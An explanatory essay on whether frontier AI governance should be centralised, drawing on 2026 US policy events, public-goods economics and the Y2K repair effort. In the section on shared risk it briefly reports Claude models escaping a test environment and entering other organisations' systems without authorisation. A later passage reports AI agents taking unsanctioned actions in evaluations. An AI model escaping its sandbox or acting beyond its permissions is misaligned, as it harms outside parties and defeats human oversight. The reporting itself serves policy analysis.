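# Should AI governance be centralised? Shared risks, the Y2K precedent and the objections

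## What centralising AI governance would mean

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The debate over centralising it is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build these models, which affect people everywhere. No single body decides for the whole world what those companies may build, which tests a model must pass or when it may go on sale. Some people think a single body should make these decisions, at least within each country. Others would leave them to several overlapping authorities, or to the companies.

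In the United States, centralising AI governance became a practical question in 2026. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves under a government agency's supervision. By mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Within three weeks Trump had signed a safety accord with AI companies and announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Washington therefore ends the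 year with a real choice about which decisions to move to a central body and how much power to give it.

### Shared risk, coordination and centralisation

A risk is shared when some of its harm falls on people other than those whose choices create or reduce it. For example, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Those organisations had no say in how Anthropic set up its tests. The risk of spending a fortune to train a model nobody wants to buy may also be large, but it falls mostly on the people who chose to take it.

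Coordination means making separate actors' decisions fit together, with or without the power to compel them. Repairing the Year 2000 computer bug worldwide took a lot of coordination because each organisation's systems exchanged data with those of others. In a current example, the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards for AI safety, though none of them can give another orders.

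Centralisation means moving information, rule-making, enforcement or AI development into one body. For example, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order the shutdown of a model, a decision that now rests largely with the company running it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

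It takes one argument to get from a shared risk to the need for coordination, and another to get from there to putting somebody in charge. Companies can coordinate without a central authority, as the accord's signatories propose to do. Centralisation also does not guarantee coordination, since two countries could each gather all their frontier development into one national project and then race each other harder than their companies did before.

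An office can also be given the job of coordinating but little power to do it. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the federal government. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes how the office fared in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly drove the response, partly because he was concerned that the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Trump then withdrew a draft executive order hours before the planned signing, without advance notice to either official. Frazier argues that the director has responsibilities but few powers apart from the president's own, so the office works only when the president listens to the director, and proposes giving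 it more authority. One episode, known largely through press reports, cannot settle whether that is right. Frazier also notes that Cairncross lacks a technical background, which makes it hard to tell whether the problem was a weak office or a director poorly suited to it. Still, anyone who favours "coordination, not command" has to explain why others would listen to the coordinator.

### Four things that one body could take over

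Moving *information* to the centre changes the least. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans a system through which AI laboratories would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would cover an earlier stage, having companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. A body that collects and shares information but cannot give orders is a clearinghouse. Some reporting systems fit this label better than others. The task force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and a duty to report on time is itself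 a narrow order.

*Rule-making* means writing the standards that developers must meet. American states can now write their own, but a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years and require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. A private body could also centralise rule-making. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exploring a joint standards body modelled on those in the financial industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

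*Enforcement* covers checking whether developers follow the rules and acting when they do not. It can be done by different bodies from those that make the rules. The European Union's AI Act is one law for the whole bloc, but the European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models while national authorities enforce most of the rest.

Centralising *development* is rather different in kind, because the central body would build frontier AI instead of supervising others who build it. A government could do this without regulating other developers, or regulate them very strictly without wanting its own laboratory.

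These functions partly depend on one another. An agency cannot shut down a model that it does not know exists, so central enforcement requires some central information-gathering. Information-gathering depends much less on enforcement, because a clearinghouse can do its work without the power to shut anything down. A person can therefore reasonably want one of the four functions and oppose the others. Someone might welcome a single national office for incident reports but dread a single national laboratory, because a bad reporting office wastes some paperwork, while a bad monopoly on the most capable models could be very hard to undo.

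Positions in the American debate split along these lines. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing but opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for industry self-regulatory bodies but denies that they can replace public oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. Such a ban would need powerful central enforcement but would not need a central laboratory.

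People who agree on the function can still disagree about which part of government should perform it. Trahan has defended her bill with Obernolte partly because it would place responsibility for AI safety in public view at the Commerce Department rather than inside the national security agencies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

### One body in a country, or one body across countries

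Each of the four can move to a national government or to an international body, and the effects are quite different. A federal AI regulator in Washington would look highly centralised to California's state government, but to Kenyans and Brazilians it would look like one more foreign authority over which they have no vote. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the position shared by governments that host no frontier developer, which have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

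Internationally, too, "a global body for AI" can mean several things. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) lists three models that are popular in the academic literature. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific knowledge, so a copy of it would centralise information. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, which comes closer to enforcement. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pools research. Chesterman recalls that when governments took up AI at the United Nations in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new institutional structure and had little money for one.

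The EU falls between the levels because it makes rules for 27 countries but covers only part of the world market. Its rules may also spread beyond its borders without a treaty, though Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about this. On one view, developers can sell the same model everywhere and add more documentation for European customers, so the EU's influence stops at its border. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and tailoring a model to each market costs money, so developers who sign the code will follow it worldwide. If the second view is right, rules could become somewhat centralised internationally without an international body.

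### Who decides about frontier AI now

For the most part, the companies do. Chesterman observes that a small number of private firms make many of the decisions that matter: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The leading developers publish safety policies, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. The company writes its own policy, interprets it and can amend it. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which executives of six companies signed, adds some structure to this. It calls for

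- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above.

The chain ends at the board rather than at a public authority, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

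The US federal government has so far centralised a little information but not much else. Leading laboratories have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, test their models. In June Trump asked, by executive order, for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force was formed in October under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Congress has passed no law giving it powers, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. At a meeting on 15 October, the force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science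 advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may, however, allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

The US government has leverage over AI companies even without a statute. Trump claimed in September that it already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over them. Chesterman, from a very different starting point, agrees that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. But the United States lacks a settled rule about when a federal body will use such powers on a frontier model.

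Congress may try to legislate. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, a few weeks after the Democrats take control of Congress. They plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), after the Republican-led Congress declined to restrict the technology. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver. The obstacle is the president's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules that both sides could accept.

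Meanwhile, the states have their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes duties relating to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules.

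The EU has gone furthest in binding developers by law. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that carry systemic risk, though critics point to repeated delays in implementing it. China already exercises central control over public releases. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers whose public services could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not cover research or models that a company keeps in-house.

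AI safety and security institutes, which several governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, test models and publish what they find. In July 2026, the British institute reported nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. But in the twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer that Schwab and colleagues mapped, counting the EU as one, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas the study covered (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

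## Why shared risks are neglected when each actor decides alone

Leaving most decisions about frontier AI to the companies matters less if those decisions are good enough for everyone else. The main argument that they are not comes from the economics of public goods, things such as clean air or national defence that benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. It has four premises:

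1. Some of the harm from frontier AI falls on people outside the company that causes it.
2. Each company therefore does less to prevent the harm than everyone together would want.
3. Voluntary bargaining does not close the gap.
4. A central body can close it.

The first premise is easy to defend. The second is mostly right, though the size of the gap varies widely between risks. The last two are much more open to question.

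### Harm to outsiders

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased hiring. A job applicant rejected by a biased program did not choose that program. In a more severe case, someone who used a model to design a pathogen could kill people who have never used a computer.

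Developers bear some of the harm from an accident. They would lose customers, and in the worst case their executives would die along with everyone else, so they have a reason to be careful. But they would also collect much of the profit if a gamble succeeded, whereas outsiders carry most of the risk for a much smaller share of the gain.

Actors neglect some risks for reasons other than the harm falling on someone else. Grey and Segerie also list accidents and the difficulty of predicting what a new model will be able to do. A company that misunderstands its own model may need better information more than better incentives.

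### How separate efforts add up

When a company delays a launch to run more tests, it bears the losses from the delay, and most of the people it makes safer share none of them. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that private returns in AI favour speed and market share, whereas society's returns depend on the ability to absorb shocks. Firms therefore invest too little in preparing for failure. The resulting coordination gap is the lack of capacity to respond together when prevention fails.

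The size of the shortfall depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that everyone may instead get only the smallest amount that anyone provides, or the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up (total effort). If the attackers come over the lowest point, its safety depends on the laziest builder (weakest link). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough (best shot).

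Knowledge about how people misuse AI is roughly a total-effort good. Each company sees attacks on its own models, and each report it shares helps the others defend theirs. In Varian's model, the company with the most to gain relative to its costs would do all the reporting, and the rest would benefit without contributing. This extreme result comes from the model's simple payoffs, and real companies would probably share the work somewhat more evenly. The shortfall in reporting also grows with the size of the group, because each company ignores the benefit to more companies.

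Keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands looks more like a weakest-link problem. Suppose five companies each hold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A thief needs only one and will target the company with the worst security, so the other four gain little by improving theirs. Free riding is less tempting here, since a company that takes less care also makes itself less safe. Varian shows that identical agents can reach the socially best level of care without outside pressure, but they can also get stuck at a lower level because nobody gains by being more careful than the rest. In his model, they reach the best level if one commits first and the others can see it. When the agents differ, reliability falls to the level that suits whoever has the least to gain from effort relative to its cost. Larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include someone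 very careless.

Safety research is closest to a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, the others do not need to find it themselves, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that AI safety may be underfunded by default for this kind of reason, and considers an international research project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. Such a project would need a lot of money but no authority over developers. But a published method only helps where developers use it, so the best-shot problem can become a weakest-link problem once the research is done.

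Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As it predicts, people free rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. A laboratory game is very different from a decision by a company with billions at stake, but the result suggests that the type of good affects how people actually behave.

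### A worked example

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies situations in which each actor's safety depends on whether others also protect themselves, with airlines as the main case. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 came aboard in a transferred bag. Two AI companies that exchange data or share a contractor are in a similar position, since an intruder who cannot get into one directly may get in through the other.

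In their numerical example, each of two firms could lose 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20 per cent chance of losing it through its own breach, an expected loss of 200. Protection removes that risk completely, but not the 10 per cent chance of harm through an unprotected partner, an expected loss of 100. If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose 280 rather than 300, because a second breach does no further damage. The partner's failure matters only in the 80 per cent of cases where the firm has not had its own breach, so the expected loss is 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280.

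What the firms do depends on the price of protection. The table shows one firm's expected cost at four prices.

| Price of protection | Partner protects: cost with / without own protection | Partner does not: cost with / without own protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 / 200 | 250 / 280 | Both protect |
| 190 | 190 / 200 | 290 / 280 | Both protect, or neither does |
| 220 | 220 / 200 | 320 / 280 | Neither protects, though both would gain if both did |
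| 300 | 300 / 200 | 400 / 280 | Neither protects, and neither regrets it |

At a price of 190, a firm with a careful partner protects itself, because the alternative is losing 200. A firm with a careless partner does not, because it would pay 190 and still face the 100 that comes through the partner, for a total of 290 instead of 280. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore stable, since no firm gains by changing course alone. Each would rather pay 190 than lose 280, so each needs only confidence that the other will protect itself. A clearinghouse that checked both firms and told each what it had found could be enough to provide that confidence.

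When protection costs 220, a firm does better without it even if it is confident that its partner will protect. Going without saves the firm 20 if its partner protects (200 against 220) and 40 if its partner doesn't (280 against 320). So neither protects and each expects to lose 280, although each would have lost only 220 if both had protected. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Somebody has to change the payoffs, and a fine of slightly more than 40 for going without protection would be enough. The firms ought to welcome the fine, since each would be 60 better off and neither would have to pay it.

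The risk that an unprotected firm imposes on its partner is the same in every row. When precaution costs 150, nobody needs to intervene. At 190 a trusted messenger may be enough, and at 220 somebody needs the power to punish. So the authority a shared risk calls for also depends on how the cost of precaution compares with the harm it prevents, and for frontier AI any such figures are largely guesswork.

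In the example, the firms need assurance at prices between 180 and 200, and enforcement at prices between 200 and 280, a range four times as wide. If *p* is the chance of a firm's own breach, the widths of the two ranges are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, so enforcement takes up more of the total when breaches are rare. This is only weak evidence that enforcement matters more than assurance, because real prices may not be spread evenly over the range and could cluster in the part where assurance works.

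The number of unprotected actors also affects how much protection is worth to each of the others, and the effect depends on how the harm spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so an airline surrounded by nine careless airlines will still pay up to about 181 for screening. A virus, however, can infect every computer on a network. If a firm has nine unprotected partners, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing the virus on, it has a 61 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>), and protection is then worth only about 77 to the firm. As the network grows, the value of protection falls towards zero. A stolen AI model is more like the virus than the bomb, because thieves can copy it as often as they like.

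### Racing

Kunreuther and Heal leave competition for the market out of their model. In the earlier example with a price of 190, assurance was enough. But if protection also takes time, a firm that skips it while its partner does not gets to market first and might take 30 from the partner. Skipping protection would then cost that firm 200 − 30 = 170, which is less than 190, so even a firm that fully trusts its partner would have a reason to skip it. The partner's total cost would rise to 320, compared with the 280 it would expect if it skipped protection too. Any head start worth more than 10 makes skipping the cheaper choice when the partner protects, so a fairly mild race can turn a problem that a clearinghouse could solve into one that requires enforcement.

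Developers' own safety policies show signs of this. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is understandable, because a careful company that falls behind may lose its business without making anyone much safer. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful of them can set the standard for all.

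Racing could also bring useful AI systems sooner, according to a research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), which locates the danger in developers who rush to be first. The argument about racing therefore supports slowing down only where the extra risk outweighs the value of having the technology earlier. It may also apply to governments, including those of the United States and China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that treating AI as a contest between global powers serves no nation's population. If this is right, the rivals have something to gain from an agreement, though each might still be tempted to break it.

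### When one misjudgement is enough

Actors can take too many risks without being selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. Each of them can take a step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and will do so if they think the benefits outweigh the harm. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one person overrates it.

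In the model, each person's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. The chance that all *N* people judge correctly is 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is 16 per cent with one person, about 50 per cent with four and over 80 per cent with ten.

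Now suppose the people are AI developers deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone run a copy of it. Even if nine of them are careful, the tenth can release a similar model. The percentages are probably only a rough guide here, because the formula assumes independent errors, while developers read the same research and often run similar tests. If their mistakes tend to coincide, an extra developer adds less danger than the formula implies.

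Bostrom and colleagues think that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could pool their evidence, take a vote, or demand a stronger case before acting. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. Even letting the tallest person decide for everybody would help, and in the model this does nearly as well as much more sophisticated methods. This supports having a single decision-maker, even one who is not especially wise, because a bad idea then gets one chance of approval instead of one from each actor.

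The reverse problem arises when any member of a group can block a good idea, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. An international AI body that gave every government a veto could therefore be too cautious or fail to adopt good rules.

The historical record fits this argument poorly, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among those with access to the documents. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises their admission. Their reply to the historical record is that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. How easily others can undo an action also matters. In 1859 a landowner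 named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so publishing them is more like releasing the rabbits than like voicing most dissenting opinions.

### What the actors can settle among themselves

A central authority would be unnecessary if the people concerned could strike a deal. Those at risk could in principle pay a developer to hold back a model, or developers could agree to take the same precautions. Groups reach such agreements more often than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

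Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of a shared resource will inevitably ruin it unless the state takes it over or private owners divide it up. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), reply that such tragedies are real but not inevitable. They describe a satellite image of the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. About three-quarters of the Russian part had deteriorated under state-owned collectives. More than a third of the Chinese part had deteriorated under a government that first imposed collectives and later divided the pasture among households. In Mongolia, where herders had kept their traditional group ownership, a tenth had deteriorated. The three countries differ in other ways too, so the image alone proves little, but evidence from irrigation in Nepal is stronger. Government-owned systems there delivered less water to the far end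 of the network than farmer-run systems did, after allowing for differences in size, slope, farmers' incomes and alternative water supplies.

Ostrom and colleagues find that agreement is easier when users of a shared resource trust one another, depend heavily on it and can monitor each other with little effort. Agreement is harder when the resource is large and complex, or when users have very different interests or no common understanding of how it works. Frontier developers meet some of the conditions for agreement. There are only a few of them, they know each other, and the signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly. But they disagree about how dangerous their models are, and none can easily see what the others are doing in their laboratories. Mengesha cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert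 a disaster. When they did not know where the danger point lay, as nobody does for AI, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

I think the bigger difference, however, is who takes part in the agreement. The Nepalese farmers who make the rules are the ones who need the water, but most of the people at risk from frontier AI have no part in any agreement between developers. In the earlier example, the two firms were content to go without protection when it cost 300. Suppose that each firm's own breach would also do 1,000 worth of damage to the public, an expected 200 per firm. Going unprotected now costs 480 per firm once the public's losses are counted, so protection is well worth 300. Bargaining with each other still wouldn't lead the firms to buy it, because the public's losses don't fall on them. Billions of people can't each negotiate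 with a developer either.

Reputation gives developers some incentive to reduce risks they would otherwise neglect. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, concerns about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI. That should help developers with good safety records win customers, but only if customers can tell who is careful. The report also notes that prominent accidents damaged the reputation of nuclear energy as a whole, and a disaster at one AI company could likewise drive customers away from its careful rivals. An industry association can put more pressure on careless companies by enforcing its own rules. Kunreuther and Heal suggest, for example, that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that do not.

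Liability changes the incentives more directly. If an unprotected firm has to pay for the harm it passes to a protected partner, going without protection costs it 300 instead of 200, and it will buy protection at 220 with no regulator involved. But someone has to prove where the harm came from. Forensic experts took many months to trace the bag that brought down Pan Am 103, and tracing a cyberattack or a new pathogen to a particular model could be harder. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit for the largest disasters. Varian adds that in weakest-link problems, making people pay for whatever harm they cause is not generally enough. A court has to set a standard of due care and charge only those who fall below it, so even liability requires someone to write a safety standard.

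Insurers could inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But an ordinary insurer covers its own client's losses whoever caused them, so it has little reason to reward the client for making others safer. If it cannot observe how careful the client is, insurance may even encourage carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering two firms would want both to protect themselves, since it would pay for harm that either caused the other. But a single insurer for the whole industry would itself be a central body. These arguments are theoretical and were developed for airlines and computer networks, so it remains unclear how much liability and insurance would restrain AI developers in practice.

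### Whether a central body would do better

Even if private arrangements fall short, a central body might do worse. In Nepal, planners replaced five farmer-owned irrigation systems with a single modern one, Chiregad. They concentrated on the engineering and did not learn the farmers' rules for sharing water and work. The new system has never supplied more than two of the villages reliably, and the land produces less than before. An AI regulator that knew less than the companies about how they build and test models could make a similar mistake.

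The two firms show how this could happen. Suppose a regulator believes that protection costs 220 when it really costs 300, and sets a fine of 150 to be on the safe side. If there is no danger to the public, both firms will spend 300 to avoid an expected loss of 280. If the danger to the public is included, the same fine does a lot of good. So the regulator has to know the costs and harms at least roughly and want to act on them. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, would undermine its motivation to act.

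Governments can also support cooperation without taking it over. Ostrom and colleagues describe how governments can bring users together, supply information, and help enforce the users' agreements. For AI, this could mean that developers draft technical standards and the state punishes violations, although someone would still have to represent the public in the drafting.

Finally, a central body can only solve the problem among the actors it covers. A regulator in Washington could stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it could not guarantee that companies in China wouldn't undercut them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse can reappear among countries, since the country most optimistic about a risky step is the most likely to permit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that coalitions often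 deal with AI risks better than individual companies or countries can. A coalition can be anything from a regular meeting to a treaty organisation with inspectors, and the economics of shared risk does not by itself determine which form to choose.

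## The Y2K repair effort: who coordinated it and whether it was needed

Before 2000, organisations across the world had to repair the same kind of computer fault by the same day, and many of them depended on one another to finish in time. Governments set up central bodies to help. Most of these could not order private companies to make repairs, and they closed within months of the deadline. Very little broke. The people who ran the repairs say this was because the work succeeded, while sceptics say there was never much to fear.

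### The two-digit date

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting in the 1990s, gives an early example in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because the computer had stored her year of birth as "88" and calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4. From 1 January 2000, this kind of subtraction would give the wrong age for almost everyone. A person born in 1960 would go overnight from 99 − 60 = 39 years old to 00 − 60 = −60.

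Storing years as two digits was sensible in the 1960s, because storage was expensive, a punched card had only 80 columns, and programmers did not expect their work to last more than a few years. By the 1990s many organisations no longer knew what was in their software. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group and found that none was confident of rebuilding their main systems without introducing errors.

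The thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, left the data alone and had the program assign the century using a cut-off. With a cut-off of 20, for instance, it would read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as 1920 to 1999. But connected systems needed the same cut-off. If one firm used 20 and its supplier used 30, the firm's system would read "25" as 1925 and the supplier's would read it as 2025. So a firm could repair its own systems properly and still get wrong dates from a partner, as with the airlines and their transferred bags.

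Some of the chips embedded in industrial equipment also depended on dates, and at first nobody knew how many. Thomas quotes a report about an aluminium plant whose control software could not handle the 366th day of 1996, a leap-year fault related to the Y2K one. The plant shut down on 31 December, and its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard in time to override it by hand, saving millions of dollars.

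### Who made the repairs

The owners of the systems did most of the work and paid for it. Americans spent about $100 billion on Y2K, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and the federal government spent only $8.5 billion of that. General Motors' European operations needed so many consultants that Deloitte hired an aircraft hangar and local hotels for them. The food company Kraft tested 832 of its production-line controllers. Of these, 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

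Private organisations also put pressure on one another. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that the client's critical systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine its member banks every month until their systems could handle cards expiring in 2000. In January 1997 the British Standards Institution published four short rules for how software should treat dates, and customers increasingly wrote them into contracts. The institution could not enforce its rules, but customers could refuse to buy from suppliers that ignored them.

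Coordination within the US government was closer to command. The president set the goal that no critical federal system should suffer disruption and made the head of each agency responsible. The White House budget office demanded quarterly progress reports, and a House subcommittee publicly graded agencies. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the share of critical systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. However, these orders applied only to the government's own staff and computers.

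### The President's Council

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, three months after Senator Robert Bennett urged him to appoint a Y2K "czar". John Koskinen, a former budget official, chaired it until it closed at the end of March 2000. The chair had to oversee the agencies' repairs, speak for the government at home and abroad, coordinate with state and local governments, and promote a suitable federal role in the private sector.

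The Council set up more than 25 working groups, one for each sector of the economy that seemed important, and worked through them with over 250 outside organisations. A federal agency led each group, usually with a trade association as its partner. The Energy Department, for example, worked on electric power with the North American Electric Reliability Council. Koskinen (2020) recalls assuring the associations that the government was there to help them, "not tell them what to do". He asked each agency to send someone who could make decisions on the spot, and he persuaded the independent regulators, who usually keep their distance from White House initiatives, to take part.

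The economist Edward Yardeni, who in March 1998 put the risk of a global recession at 40 per cent, titled a section of *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) "Clinton's New Council Too Weak". But Koskinen had ways of making people act without ordering them to. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting any governor who had not appointed one to do so quickly. He also got the working groups to publish quarterly progress reports from January 1999. When the oil and gas industry worried that admitting it was only 40 per cent finished would cause panic, Koskinen replied that people would trust an industry more if it admitted this, and would then believe it when it reported that the work was done.

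For the date change itself, the government opened an Information Coordination Center with up to 200 staff. Agencies, states and industries reported to it twice a day, marking their status as green, yellow or red. Many senior officials were present, but the centre was expressly not a decision-making body.

### Getting companies to talk

Companies had good reasons to keep quiet about Y2K. A firm that admitted to problems might lose customers, and one that wrongly vouched for a product might be sued. Koskinen remembers finance and telecommunications representatives telling him that their lawyers had forbidden them to exchange information with competitors, for fear of breaking antitrust law.

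Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, put pressure on firms. The Senate's special committee, formed in April 1998, held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters. It had no power to legislate, but it believed its letters helped to make Y2K the responsibility of top managers instead of technicians. The SEC reminded listed companies that the laws against fraud covered what they told investors about Y2K, and took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. It had stepped up its efforts when Bennett proposed a bill on the subject, which the committee attributes to the threat of legislation. These measures compelled firms to disclose their condition but not to repair anything.

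The U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) took the opposite approach and protected those who shared information. It included an exemption from antitrust law, the legal obstacle that AI companies now cite in their own safety talks. The exemption ran from 19 October 1998 until 14 July 2001 and covered agreements made solely to prevent or correct Y2K failures, or to share information that would help others do so. Companies could not use it to organise a boycott, divide up a market or fix prices or output, and courts had to read it narrowly.

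The act also limited liability. In most private lawsuits over a false Y2K statement, the plaintiff needed clear and convincing evidence that the statement was important and that whoever made it knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. The act did not require companies to answer special federal requests for information, but if they did, the government would keep their answers confidential and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit.

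According to the Council, whose account GAO repeats, large telephone companies became willing to share what they knew with smaller ones after the act passed, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences on the faults they had found. The Council had lobbied for the act, so it had reason to view the results favourably. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published four months after the act passed, the Senate committee still found disclosure poor and complained that companies were not cooperating. The act had reduced the legal risk of disclosure, but a company could still lose business by admitting that it was behind.

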